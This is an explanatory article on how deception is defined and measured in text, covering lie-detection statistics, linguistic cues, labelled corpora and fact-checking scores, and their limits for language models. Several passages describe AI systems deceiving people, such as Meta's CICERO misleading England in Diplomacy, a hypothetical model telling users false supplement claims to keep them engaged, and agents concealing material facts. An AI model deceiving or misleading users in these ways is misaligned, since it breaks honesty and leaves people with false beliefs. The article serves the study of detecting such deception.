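# Metrics for detecting deception in text and dialogue, and their limits for language models

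## What deception is and what a score can observe

Deception detection in text means judging, from what someone wrote or said, whether they misled their audience. Psychologists and computer scientists first studied it in statements by people. The same question now arises for language models, which produce text by predicting each next word or word fragment from what came before, and which answer questions, negotiate and carry out tasks for users. A deception metric is a rule that converts a text or conversation into a number. Researchers have based such rules on the wording of a text, the truth of its claims, labels from the people taking part, ratings by outside judges, and what the listener ends up believing.

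Deception differs from error in what the speaker believed and intended, neither of which appears in the text. How well a score can detect deception without that information depends on the definition of deception, and existing definitions conflict.

### Lying and deceiving

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it. The statement can still be true. In the entry's example, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, but Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Under the traditional definition,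 Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true. Someone who says something false but believes it has made an honest mistake and has not lied.

A lie is still a lie if the hearer sees through it, but deception has to succeed. The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, so if no false belief results, there was at most an attempt. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) gives the example of an estate agent who lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who turns out to be a skilled carpenter. The agent has lied but has deceived nobody, because the carpenter knows better. A score computed only from the speaker's text can therefore bear on lying or attempted deception, but it cannot establish that anyone was deceived.

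Heidenreich reviews attempts to write these notions in modal logic, a logic with extra symbols for what an agent believes or intends. The definition of lying that he finds most complete, by Sakama and colleagues, is

C<sub>ij</sub> p ∧ B<sub>i</sub> ¬p ∧ I<sub>i</sub> B<sub>j</sub> p

Speaker *i* lies to listener *j* when *i* communicates *p* to *j*, believes that *p* is false, and intends *j* to believe *p*. Only the communication is observable. A similar formula describes what philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call bullshit, where the speaker asserts *p* while believing neither *p* nor its opposite. This may fit some output of language models better than lying does, since a model need not have a settled view on everything it asserts.

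Most definitions of lying require an intention to deceive, but some philosophers drop this requirement. Thomas Carson holds that a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant is lying, even if the court already knows the truth and the witness does not expect to convince it.

### Whether deception needs intent

The dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", does not require intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steffi, who mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Paul believes her, so under this definition she has deceived him.

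Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in a 1977 article that still shapes the debate, accept that deception can be unintentional. Their definition covers causing or sustaining a false belief and destroying or preventing a true one, whether the deceiver brings these about or lets them happen. Carson and many others reply that deceiving, like lying, must be intentional, and they reserve the word "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Carson does agree that one can deceive by sustaining a false belief.

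This dispute affects measurement. If Chisholm and Feehan are right, a researcher who counts the false beliefs a speaker caused has counted at least part of the speaker's deception. If Carson is right, the researcher has counted instances of misleading, and needs separate evidence of intent before calling any of them deception. Deception in the broad sense is causing or maintaining a false belief in someone, and deception in the strict sense is doing so intentionally.

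### True statements that mislead, and silence

A speaker can deceive with a true statement, chosen so that the listener infers something false. This is called a misleading truth. The best-known example is the perjury case *Bronston v. United States*.

Samuel Bronston owned a film production company that had sought an arrangement with its creditors. At a hearing in June 1966, a lawyer for one creditor asked him under oath whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks. He said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true, but Bronston did not mention that he had held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, until June 1964, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000.

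A jury convicted Bronston of perjury and an appeals court upheld the verdict, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in 1973. The statute punishes a witness who states something he does not believe to be true, and Bronston had only implied such a thing. The Court granted that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably draw the false inference, and that the answers may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade". In its view, the lawyer should have dealt with this by asking another question. The Court also refused to let juries guess whether a true but unresponsive answer was meant to mislead, because honest witnesses under pressure give unresponsive answers too. Perjury therefore depends on whether the speaker believed the literal statement, regardless of whether he meant to mislead.

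A footnote to the opinion explains how the answer could mislead. A questioner assumes that a competent witness does not reply with irrelevancies, and the company's Zurich account is relevant to a question about Bronston's own accounts only if the answer also implies that he had none. Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. Another footnote is relevant to any method that checks sentences one at a time. The trial judge had imagined a man who entered a store fifty times and, when asked how often, said five. The judge thought this answer was "technically true", but the Supreme Court doubted it because the truth of an answer depends on the question.

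In omission, the speaker leaves out relevant true information, so that a false belief forms or persists. In Heidenreich's example, an estate agent does not tell the customer that the last tenant moved out because of noisy neighbours. Omission is not lying on the traditional definition, which requires a statement. Whether it is deception depends on the case and the author. Chisholm and Feehan count it as deception, while critics answer that keeping people ignorant differs from giving them a false belief.

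Omission is hard to score because every utterance leaves out nearly everything. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language models that operate software tools, counts silence as concealment only if the model knew the withheld fact, the fact was material, and the response would leave the user with a false understanding. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested for fabricated content, only nine tested for omission, and three touched on true statements that mislead.

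### Definitions written for AI systems

Researchers disagree about whether a language model believes or intends anything, so several have tried to define deception for AI systems without those terms. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in others "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth", such as winning a game or pleasing the user. One of its examples is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. England's false belief helped the planned attack, whether or not CICERO believed or intended anything.

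The words "systematically" and "in the pursuit of" are meant to exclude plain error, but they only partly do so. Park and colleagues also list models that repeat popular misconceptions from their training text, such as that cracking one's knuckles may cause arthritis. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that a model can repeat such a claim simply because its training made the false continuation likely, not because of the claim's effect on the reader. Shi and colleagues, who credit their definition to Park and colleagues, drop the clause about pursuing another outcome. Their definition covers output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, so a chatbot's invented citations count as deception without further argument.

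In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) holds that a system has the minimal capacity to deceive if it can behave in ways that cause false beliefs and does so because those false beliefs serve its goals. Its "goals" are whatever goals are useful to ascribe to it when explaining its behaviour. This defines a capacity, so it does not directly classify single statements as deceptive or honest.

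Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, shows the problem with identifying deception by whether a speaker causes a false belief that serves their goal. Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. John laughs at her, since it is Monday. She hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe her. Mary has caused a false belief that serves her goal of escaping his mockery, but she believed what she told him. Thormann's example for language models has the same structure: a model trained on forum posts about a seahorse emoji assures a user that one exists and, when challenged, supplies a link. Dung agrees that when a system has beliefs, they matter more than whether the false belief was useful to it. This seems right, and it means that a metric also has to establish what the speaker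 believes.

### Six quantities and four test cases

The definitions use six elements: the facts, the speaker's belief about them, the speaker's aim, the utterance, the listener's belief before it, and the listener's belief after it. A probability can represent the listener's belief in a claim, with 0.5 meaning undecided and 1 meaning certain that the claim is true.

Some formal treatments cannot represent all six. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies conversations such as one between the seller and the buyer of a house. It represents the house as a list of yes-or-no facts. Each utterance by the seller asserts, denies or omits each fact, and the buyer's belief about each fact changes during the conversation. The seller observes the facts directly, so the formalism cannot represent a seller who is honestly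 mistaken about the house.

Four cases illustrate these differences. In each, a buyer who is unsure whether a house has a garage asks about it and ends up certain that it does.

| Case | Is there a garage? | What the seller believes | What the seller wants | What the seller says | Buyer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | There is none | The buyer to believe there is one | "There is a garage" | 0.5 → 1 |
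| Honest mistake | No | There is one (misread the listing) | To inform the buyer | "There is a garage" | 0.5 → 1 |
| Misleading truth | No | There is none | The buyer to infer there is one | "The last owner kept two cars here" | 0.5 → 1 |
| Accidental truth | Yes (builders have just finished it) | There is none | The buyer to believe there is one | "There is a garage" | 0.5 → 1 |

The liar lies and deceives on every definition above. The mistaken seller does not lie, and deceives only in the broad sense of Chisholm and Feehan. The seller who mentions the two cars does not lie on the traditional definition, since the statement is true and the seller believes it, but deceives in both senses. The seller of the new garage is Ibbieta over again: a lie, and no deception about the garage, because the buyer ends up believing something true. (The buyer does end up with a false belief about what the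 seller thinks, and Chisholm and Feehan regard that as the falsehood a liar normally puts across.)

Consider scores that depend only on the facts, the utterance, and the listener's beliefs before and after hearing it. In both the lie and the honest mistake, there is no garage, the seller says "there is a garage", and the listener's belief that there is one rises from 0.5 to 1. Every such score therefore gives the two cases the same value, however well its inputs are measured. Only evidence about the seller's belief or aim can separate them, such as the listing with the seller's notes on it or what the seller told a friend who was not buying.

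The lie and the accidental truth differ only in the facts, since the seller's thoughts and words are the same in both. The lie and the misleading truth differ only in the wording, which changes whether the seller's statement is true.

The first problem is more severe for language models. Shi and colleagues imagine a model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for different reasons. It may lack the information and have produced a plausible sentence, it may have access to contrary evidence but have learned in training to agree with users, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve.

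### The statistics that describe how well a score works

A lie detector here is a classifier that outputs how likely it is that a statement was a lie. Researchers test it by comparing its output with ground truth, the labels they treat as correct. Suppose ten of 100 statements are lies and the detector flags twelve statements.

| | Lies | Honest statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 6 | 12 |
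| Not flagged | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all statements that the detector classifies correctly, which here is (6 + 84) / 100, or 90%. A detector that calls every statement honest would also be 90% accurate.

*Precision* is the share of flagged statements that are lies, here 6 of 12, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Flagging more statements usually raises recall but lowers precision, because it catches more lies and also accuses more honest speakers. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.55. It is low whenever precision or recall is low.

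*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. Researchers mostly use it to compare two human judges, but it works equally well for comparing a detector with ground truth. Suppose 10% of statements are labeled deceptive, and a detector flags 12% of statements and agrees with the labels on 90%. Flagging 12% at random would give an average agreement of 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 80.4%. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the detector achieves: (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A detector that calls every statement honest gets 0, despite its 90% accuracy.

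The problem gets worse when lies are rarer. If the same detector, which flags 60% of lies and one honest statement in fifteen, scores 1,000 statements of which only ten are lies, it again catches six lies but also flags 66 of the 990 honest statements. Precision falls from 50% to about 8% (6 of 72) and kappa falls to 0.13, yet accuracy rises to 93%. Calling every statement honest would give 99% accuracy. Precision measured on a test set that is half lies is therefore a poor guide to precision in a setting where almost everybody is telling the truth.

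The last of these statistics, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies to detectors that output a number and let the user choose the threshold above which a statement counts as a lie. It summarises performance over all thresholds and equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher number than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting half. Suppose two lies get 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest statements get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie gets the higher number in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUROC does not depend on how common lies are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors across datasets. For the same reason, a detector with a high AUROC can still make many false accusations when lies are rare.

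### Construct validity

All of these statistics compare a score with labels that somebody supplied, so none of them can show that the labels or the score concern deception. Psychologists say a score has construct validity if it measures what it is named after.

Deceptive regret, a measure that Abdulhai and colleagues took from earlier work, illustrates the gap. It is the average size of the change in the listener's beliefs per utterance, regardless of direction. The lie about the garage moves the buyer's belief from 0.5 to 1, so it scores 0.5. The accidental truth gets the same score, and so does an honest seller who is asked about a house with a garage and says that it has one. Abdulhai and colleagues note that the measure does not distinguish listeners who were misled from listeners who learned something, though it may be a good measure of influence.

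Shkolnikov makes a related point about behaviour with a system that tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time, it outputs that it will trade and will not admit it. An evaluator who scores only the outcome will record a 25% deception rate, although the second coin is unrelated to the first or to anyone's beliefs.

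Agreement among judges does not prevent this kind of error. Two judges who label every false statement deceptive will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and a detector trained on their labels might reach an AUROC close to 1. In the garage cases, both the judges and the detector would label the seller who misread the listing deceptive and the seller who mentioned the two cars not deceptive.

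## Scoring the wording of a text

A score based on wording measures how a statement is phrased, including its length, pronouns and amount of detail, rather than whether it is true. If such a score worked, it would give evidence about the speaker's state of mind without anyone having to know the facts. Psychologists call a feature that may differ between lies and honest statements a cue. *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) dates the first study to count liars' words by computer to 1974.

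### Why liars might use different words

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) traces most cues to a few psychological theories. According to the *cognitive load* theory, lying takes more effort than telling the truth because the liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent. Liars should therefore produce shorter, simpler statements, with fewer exclusive words ("but", "except", "without"), which draw distinctions, and more verbs of motion ("walk", "go"), which are easy to fit into a story. According to the *self-distancing* theory, liars avoid tying themselves to what they say, so they use "I" and "my" less often and "he", "she" and "they" more often.

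*Reality monitoring* began as a theory of memory. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued in 1981 that people experience real events through the senses, so their memories of them contain sights, sounds, places and times (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, *Verbal Lie Detection*, 2022). Memories of imagined events contain more reasoning, such as working out that one must have worn a coat because the night was cold. Deception researchers assume that a liar is describing something imagined, so they expect lies to contain less sensory and spatial detail.

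The *verifiability approach* is based on a dilemma that liars face. People find detailed stories more believable, but an investigator can check details. Liars should therefore prefer details that nobody can check, and leave out named companions, phone calls, receipts and places with security cameras.

These cues are side effects of lying, and other things can produce them. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which truth-tellers and liars carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could answer truthfully. They still gave fewer details than the truth-tellers, apparently because people with something to hide keep their stories simple. Velutharambath and colleagues note that the effort of speaking a second language can also make truthful accounts simpler and less detailed. They cite research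 in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less often than truth-tellers, while liars from collectivistic cultures used it more.

### From cues to a score

The easiest method is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), the program most researchers use, compares each word of a text with lists for categories such as first-person pronouns or negative emotions, and reports the share of words in each category.

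The following two invented accounts describe the same evening in 25 words each. The first reads, "I left the office at six and took the bus with my sister. It was raining, but we got off early because I wanted bread." The second reads, "The office closed at six, then there was the bus. The rain was heavy and everyone was angry, so the walk home was really miserable." Suppose a set of comparison texts has the averages and standard deviations below. The standardised value, or *z*, of each share is the share minus the average, divided by the standard deviation.

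| Category | Comparison texts: average (standard deviation) | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 8% (4) | 12%, *z* = +1 | 0%, *z* = −2 |
| Exclusive words | 2% (2) | 4%, *z* = +1 | 0%, *z* = −1 |
| Negative emotion words | 2% (2) | 0%, *z* = −1 | 8%, *z* = +3 |

According to the theories, liars use fewer words of the first two kinds, and researchers expect them to use more negative emotion words. A simple deception score is therefore the third *z* minus the other two. The first account scores −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and the second scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the second looks much more like a lie. But the same honest person could have written both accounts and simply been in a worse mood when writing the second.

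A trained classifier learns its weights from texts labelled honest or deceptive. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels and converts the weighted sum *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>). If each category had a weight of 0.2, with the same signs as above, *s* would be −0.6 for the first account and 1.2 for the second, giving probabilities of 35% and 77%. More recent classifiers are language models that researchers *fine-tune*, or train further, on the labelled texts. These models do not need a list of cues and can use any pattern of wording that correlates with the labels.

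Coding by hand takes longer but can capture content that word lists miss. Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) grew out of work on children's testimony about sexual abuse. Experts look for 19 features that are supposedly more common in true accounts, such as unexpected complications and spontaneous corrections. Depending on the study, they rate how strongly each feature is present or count how often it occurs, and researchers add up the results. Coders using reality monitoring do the same for sensory and contextual details.

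The result depends heavily on what is counted. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022), in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, give the example of a man who says he went shopping one afternoon with his friend Fred and bought trousers and two pairs of shoes. They count nine verifiable details but only one verifiable source, Fred. They also report that there are no cut-off points for deciding from such totals that someone is lying.

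### What studies of human liars have found

Researchers usually express the strength of a cue as *d*, the difference between the cue's average values for truth-tellers and liars divided by the standard deviation within the groups (*g* is nearly the same). If the cue's values are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, its AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

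The standard reference is a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, which pooled 1,338 estimates from earlier studies, covering 158 cues to deception. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* (Sporer and Ulatowska, 2021) reports that the median *d* was 0.10. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53.

Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues (2015), in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, did the same for 79 cues that computers count, using 44 studies. Most differences were in the direction that the theories predict. Liars showed more signs of cognitive load, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more, used fewer words about the senses and referred less often to thinking. Contrary to prediction, liars did not sound more uncertain; Hauch's dissertation, which contains the same analysis, reports that truth-tellers used slightly more words of uncertainty.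 The average effect was small, and most effects varied with the kind of event, the speaker's motivation and other circumstances. True accounts were longer, with a *d* of 0.25, which made length one of the better cues. Vrij and colleagues give pooled effects no larger than 0.18 in either direction for self-references, negative emotion words and variety of vocabulary.

Even these figures may be too high. Suppose that a cue is useless and that many teams test it, each with 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers. With groups this small, a difference must reach about *d* = 0.64 to be statistically significant, and some teams will find one that large by chance. If journals publish only the significant results in the predicted direction, the published average will exceed 0.64 even though the true effect is zero. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, simulated this kind of process and concluded that publication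 bias, small studies and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many reported effects. The most damaging result, as summarised by Brennen and Magnussen (2022) in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, is that given only slight publication bias, the existing findings look like what one would expect if people could not use any verbal or nonverbal cue to spot a lie. Luke also found that the more often researchers had studied a cue, the less evidence there was that it worked.

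Sporer and Ulatowska reply that this criticism rests on old data. Nearly all the studies in DePaulo's collection date from 1970 to 1997, when researchers mostly studied behaviour and voice. Only six of the studies reported any CBCA criterion, and only four reported any reality monitoring criterion. Later meta-analyses of what people say have found larger effects, especially for total scores that combine several criteria. The table lists effects from these meta-analyses, as reported by Vrij and colleagues and by Sporer and Ulatowska, with the AUROC each implies.

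| Measure (higher for truth-tellers) | Effect size | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of account | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Verifiable details | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Total CBCA score, adults | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Total reality monitoring score | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Total CBCA score, children | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Verifiable details, after a request for checkable ones | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Sporer and Ulatowska warn that small samples and selective reporting affect the newer studies too. Brennen and Magnussen point out that the inventors of the verifiability approach worked on many of the studies that found the largest effects for it.

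Brennen and Magnussen also cite calculations for CBCA that start from an optimistic estimate of its effect. A threshold that catches 95% of lies would also flag 75% of true statements as lies, and one that flags only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. Among 1,000 statements of which 100 are lies, the first threshold would flag 95 lies and 675 true statements, for a precision of 12%.

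Vrij and colleagues report their largest effect, a *d* of 1.06, for checking whether a suspect's statement is consistent with evidence the interviewer has held back. This method requires some knowledge of the facts, which scores based on wording try to do without.

### How the texts got their labels

A classifier can only learn the difference between texts labelled deceptive and texts labelled honest. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combines 14 English corpora, with about 164,000 texts in total, whose labels come from very different procedures.

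OpSpam, a well-known corpus of hotel reviews, takes its honest reviews from sites such as TripAdvisor and its deceptive ones from crowd workers paid to invent them. The two groups therefore differ in more than honesty, since the honest reviewers had presumably stayed at the hotel and chose to write about it, while the crowd workers were paid to write. A classifier that separates the groups may have learned to recognise paid writing. The honesty of the real reviews is also an assumption, because nobody knows what their authors believed.

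Opinion corpora avoid part of this problem by having the same person write on both sides. In DecOp, participants gave their true opinion on topics such as euthanasia or cannabis and also argued against it. In a corpus of 121 statements from court trials, the labels rest on the evidence and the verdict, so a wrongful conviction would produce a wrong label. The Mafiascum corpus comes from an online game in which some players secretly receive a deceptive role. Each label applies to everything a player wrote in a game, on average about 4,700 words and punctuation marks, including any sincere statements. In another corpus, taken from the board game *Diplomacy*, the senders labelled their own messages.

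Most of these labels also treat a text as wholly honest or wholly deceptive, but people often mix truth and lies. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, had about 1,000 participants describe a real event, such as a job interview or a speeding fine, and then rewrite the account with some false details that would benefit them. About two-thirds of a typical deceptive version was still true. A fine-tuned language model, Llama-3-8B, distinguished the honest versions from the altered ones with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

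### Testing a classifier on somebody else's lies

If classifiers learn to recognise deception, they should still work on texts from another corpus. Velutharambath and Klinger first checked the cues and found none that was consistent across corpora and subject areas. The word "I" was more common in the deceptive texts in eight of the 14 corpora, contrary to the self-distancing theory. The correlation between "I" and honesty was −0.33 in OpSpam, where the invented hotel reviews contained more of it, and +0.39 in an early corpus of Amazon book reviews. Someone inventing a hotel stay has good reason to write "I" often, because the review has to suggest that they were there.

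They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on each corpus and tested it on all the others. It usually did best on the corpus it was trained on, and transferred better between similar corpora. Some of the better transfer results are less impressive than they seem, because labelling every review deceptive could score as well. A model trained on the Boulder Lies and Truth corpus of product and hotel reviews reached an F1 of 0.66 on OpSpam, where half the reviews are deceptive and labelling them all deceptive would give 0.67. A model trained on OpSpam reached 0.76 on the Boulder corpus, but the paper's text and table disagree on whether 30% or 70% of the Boulder reviews are deceptive. If it is 70%, labelling them all deceptive would give 0.82.

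Models trained and tested on the same corpus, either Mafiascum or *Diplomacy*, had an F1 of 0, as they correctly identified no deceptive texts. Their accuracy was still 77% on Mafiascum and 95% on *Diplomacy*, because those are the shares of honest texts in the two corpora.

### Labels from what the writers believed

Velutharambath and colleagues built three corpora, together called DeFaBel, to separate deception from factual error. They asked people to argue for a claim and recorded whether the writers believed it. An argument that camels store water in their humps is honest if the writer believes it, and deceptive if the writer thinks the humps store fat. An argument that the humps store fat is correct, but it is still deceptive if the writer thinks they store water.

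The first corpus, in German, uses 30 questions on which people's beliefs varied widely, based on a list of common misconceptions. Participants had to write a persuasive text for an assigned claim and then say whether they believed it. This produced 1,031 texts, 643 of them deceptive. Asking about belief after the writing task is a weakness, because participants may talk themselves into the claim while arguing for it, and their stated belief would then give the wrong label.

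The second German corpus and an English one correct for this. Each participant saw five pairs of opposing claims, chose the claim they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and explained their reasons. They then wrote two arguments in random order, one for the claim and one for its opposite. To raise the stakes, participants were told that convincing arguments would earn a bonus and that the texts would appear in a public forum. The two corpora contain 968 and 804 texts, half of them deceptive.

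None of the usual cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three corpora after a correction for testing many cues at once. Some cues had significant correlations in four older English corpora, but these were weak, and the cues differed between corpora. A LIWC score for "authentic" language correlated with honesty in the two corpora of opinions, but with deception in a corpus of single-sentence statements and another of personal plans.

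The classifiers did no better. The researchers trained some on cue counts and made others by fine-tuning language models, then tested them on topics absent from the training texts. They averaged the F1 scores for deceptive and honest texts, so guessing would score about 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.7 to 0.8 on DecOp, close to 0.5 on the second German corpus and the English one, and below 0.5 on the first German corpus.

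The study also asked general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Mistral, to judge the texts. It told them that authors can hold false beliefs and that intention matters more than factual accuracy. With a simple prompt, the models labelled most DeFaBel texts honest. Asking smaller models to reason step by step made them more likely to label texts deceptive. More detailed instructions, examples and larger models brought no consistent improvement, and most of the best scores on DeFaBel were between 0.53 and 0.57.

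The reasons Mistral gave for its errors suggest that it treated factual correctness as a stand-in for honesty. When it labeled an honest text deceptive, the most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science. When it missed a deceptive text in DeFaBel, it often cited the accuracy of the claims. For example, one participant who believed that camels store water in their humps argued that they store fat, and Mistral labeled the author honest because the information was correct. Its fact-checking was also unreliable, since it described an argument that the humps store water as accurate. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answers, but the errors are consistent with Mistral judging honesty by factual correctness.

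The DeFaBel results do not rule out cues as weak as the typical one in the older literature. DePaulo's median effect of *d* = 0.10 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 in groups of equal size. With 804 texts, a correlation must reach about 0.07 to be significant, even before the correction for multiple tests. However, a cue with a correlation of 0.05 would be of little use for judging a single text.

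It is also unclear why the cues were stronger in DecOp, where people argued against their own views too. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that classifiers rely on accidental patterns in the older corpora. But only DeFaBel's writers were asked to be persuasive, and the researchers suggest that persuasive writing may hide signs of lying that would show elsewhere. The stakes were low in both datasets, and lies told under real pressure might read differently.

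### When the writer is a language model

The theories behind these cues are about people, and their assumptions may not hold for language models. According to cognitive load theory, inventing a story takes effort that the speaker needs for other things, but a standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation per word fragment whether the sentence is true or false. Reality monitoring is based on the idea that honest speakers draw on memories of what they saw and heard, but a model can fluently describe the smell of a hotel lobby without ever having been in one, so sensory detail gives little reason to believe it. How often a model writes "I" and how long its answers are depend heavily on its training and instructions.

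The verifiability approach may carry over better to language models because it depends on a liar's strategy. A model that had learned to avoid detection might leave out details that a user could check. But a model can also invent checkable details, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. If the score counts these details without anyone checking them, the invented ones would make the text appear more honest.

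Models might still show human cues because they learned to write from human text and could imitate the way people write when they lie. Testing this would run into the labelling problem again. The easy way to collect lies from a model is to tell it to lie, but its answers might then differ from honest ones because of the instruction, much as the invented hotel reviews may differ because they were commissioned. The model might also tell the truth despite the instruction. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chuang and colleagues, in which language models tended to produce scientifically accurate statements even when prompted to argue the opposite.

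The lie, the honest mistake and the accidental truth in the garage example have the same wording, so a word list, a human coder or a trained classifier must give them the same score. Only the misleading truth can score differently, and it is likely to look more honest because "The last owner kept two cars here" is longer than "There is a garage" and includes a number, a person and something the buyer could check.

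## Checking claims against facts and sources

The lie about the garage and the accidental truth use the same words, so no score based on wording can tell them apart. Checking the words against the facts can, because only one of the houses has a garage. Journalists do this by hand, and over the past decade researchers have built programs to automate it. Researchers now use some of these programs to measure deception in language models.

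### From a claim to a verdict

An automatic fact-checker usually finds the claims in a text that are specific enough to check, searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each, and labels each claim *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*. The last label means the evidence is inconclusive, so the claim may well be true.

Much later work follows the format of FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from then labelled it and picked out the sentences that justified the label. They had to be cautious. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so the recommended label for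 the claim that she is Canadian was "not enough information".

*Label accuracy* is the share of claims that a system labels correctly. The *FEVER score* counts a supported or refuted claim as correct only if the system also returns at least one complete set of sentences that justifies the label. The table shows an imaginary system's answers to five claims, the first four from the dataset's documentation and the last invented.

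| Claim | Correct label | System's answer | Label correct? | Counts for FEVER score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA | Supported | Supported, citing only a sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County | Yes | No |
| Fiji's largest island is Kauai | Refuted | Refuted, citing a sentence that calls Kauai a Hawaiian island | Yes | Yes |
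| Akshay Kumar is an actor | Supported | Supported, citing a sentence about one of his film roles | Yes | Yes |
| Shakira is Canadian | Not enough information | Refuted, citing the sentence that calls her Colombian | No | No |
| Shakira dislikes rain | Not enough information | Not enough information | Yes | Yes |

Label accuracy is 4/5, or 80%, and the FEVER score is 3/5, or 60%. The first answer doesn't count toward the FEVER score because the system gave no evidence that Los Angeles County is the most populous. The last answer needs no evidence.

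*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes the first public competition on the dataset. The best of 23 teams reached a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%. Answering "not enough information" every time would have scored 33.33% on both, since each label applied to a third of the test claims. Volunteers later rechecked 618 claims that at least one system had got wrong. They found that Wikipedia did contain the evidence for 87 of those labelled "not enough information", so the reference labels depend partly on how thoroughly the annotators searched.

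### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A FEVER claim is a single short sentence, while a language model's answer may contain dozens of claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a verdict on the whole sentence would hide a lot. Their method has a language model split the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check each against a chosen source. The score of an answer *y* is

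*f*(*y*) = supported atomic facts in *y* / all atomic facts in *y*

A model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding prompts it declined to answer. The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. The last assumption fits poorly with measuring deception, because a house buyer may care whether there is a garage but not what colour the front door is.

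Suppose a seller writes, "Built in 1962, the house has three bedrooms, a new roof and a garage. The garden faces south, and there is a school nearby." The listing confirms the year, the bedrooms, the roof and the garden, but it contradicts the claim about the garage and doesn't mention a school. It supports four of the six claims, so the score is 67%.

The two failures differ because the listing contradicts one claim but doesn't mention the other. An unsupported claim is therefore not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported in answers from PerplexityAI, a system with web search. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In seven, the page left out something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. Five were matters of opinion, and three were the annotators' mistakes.

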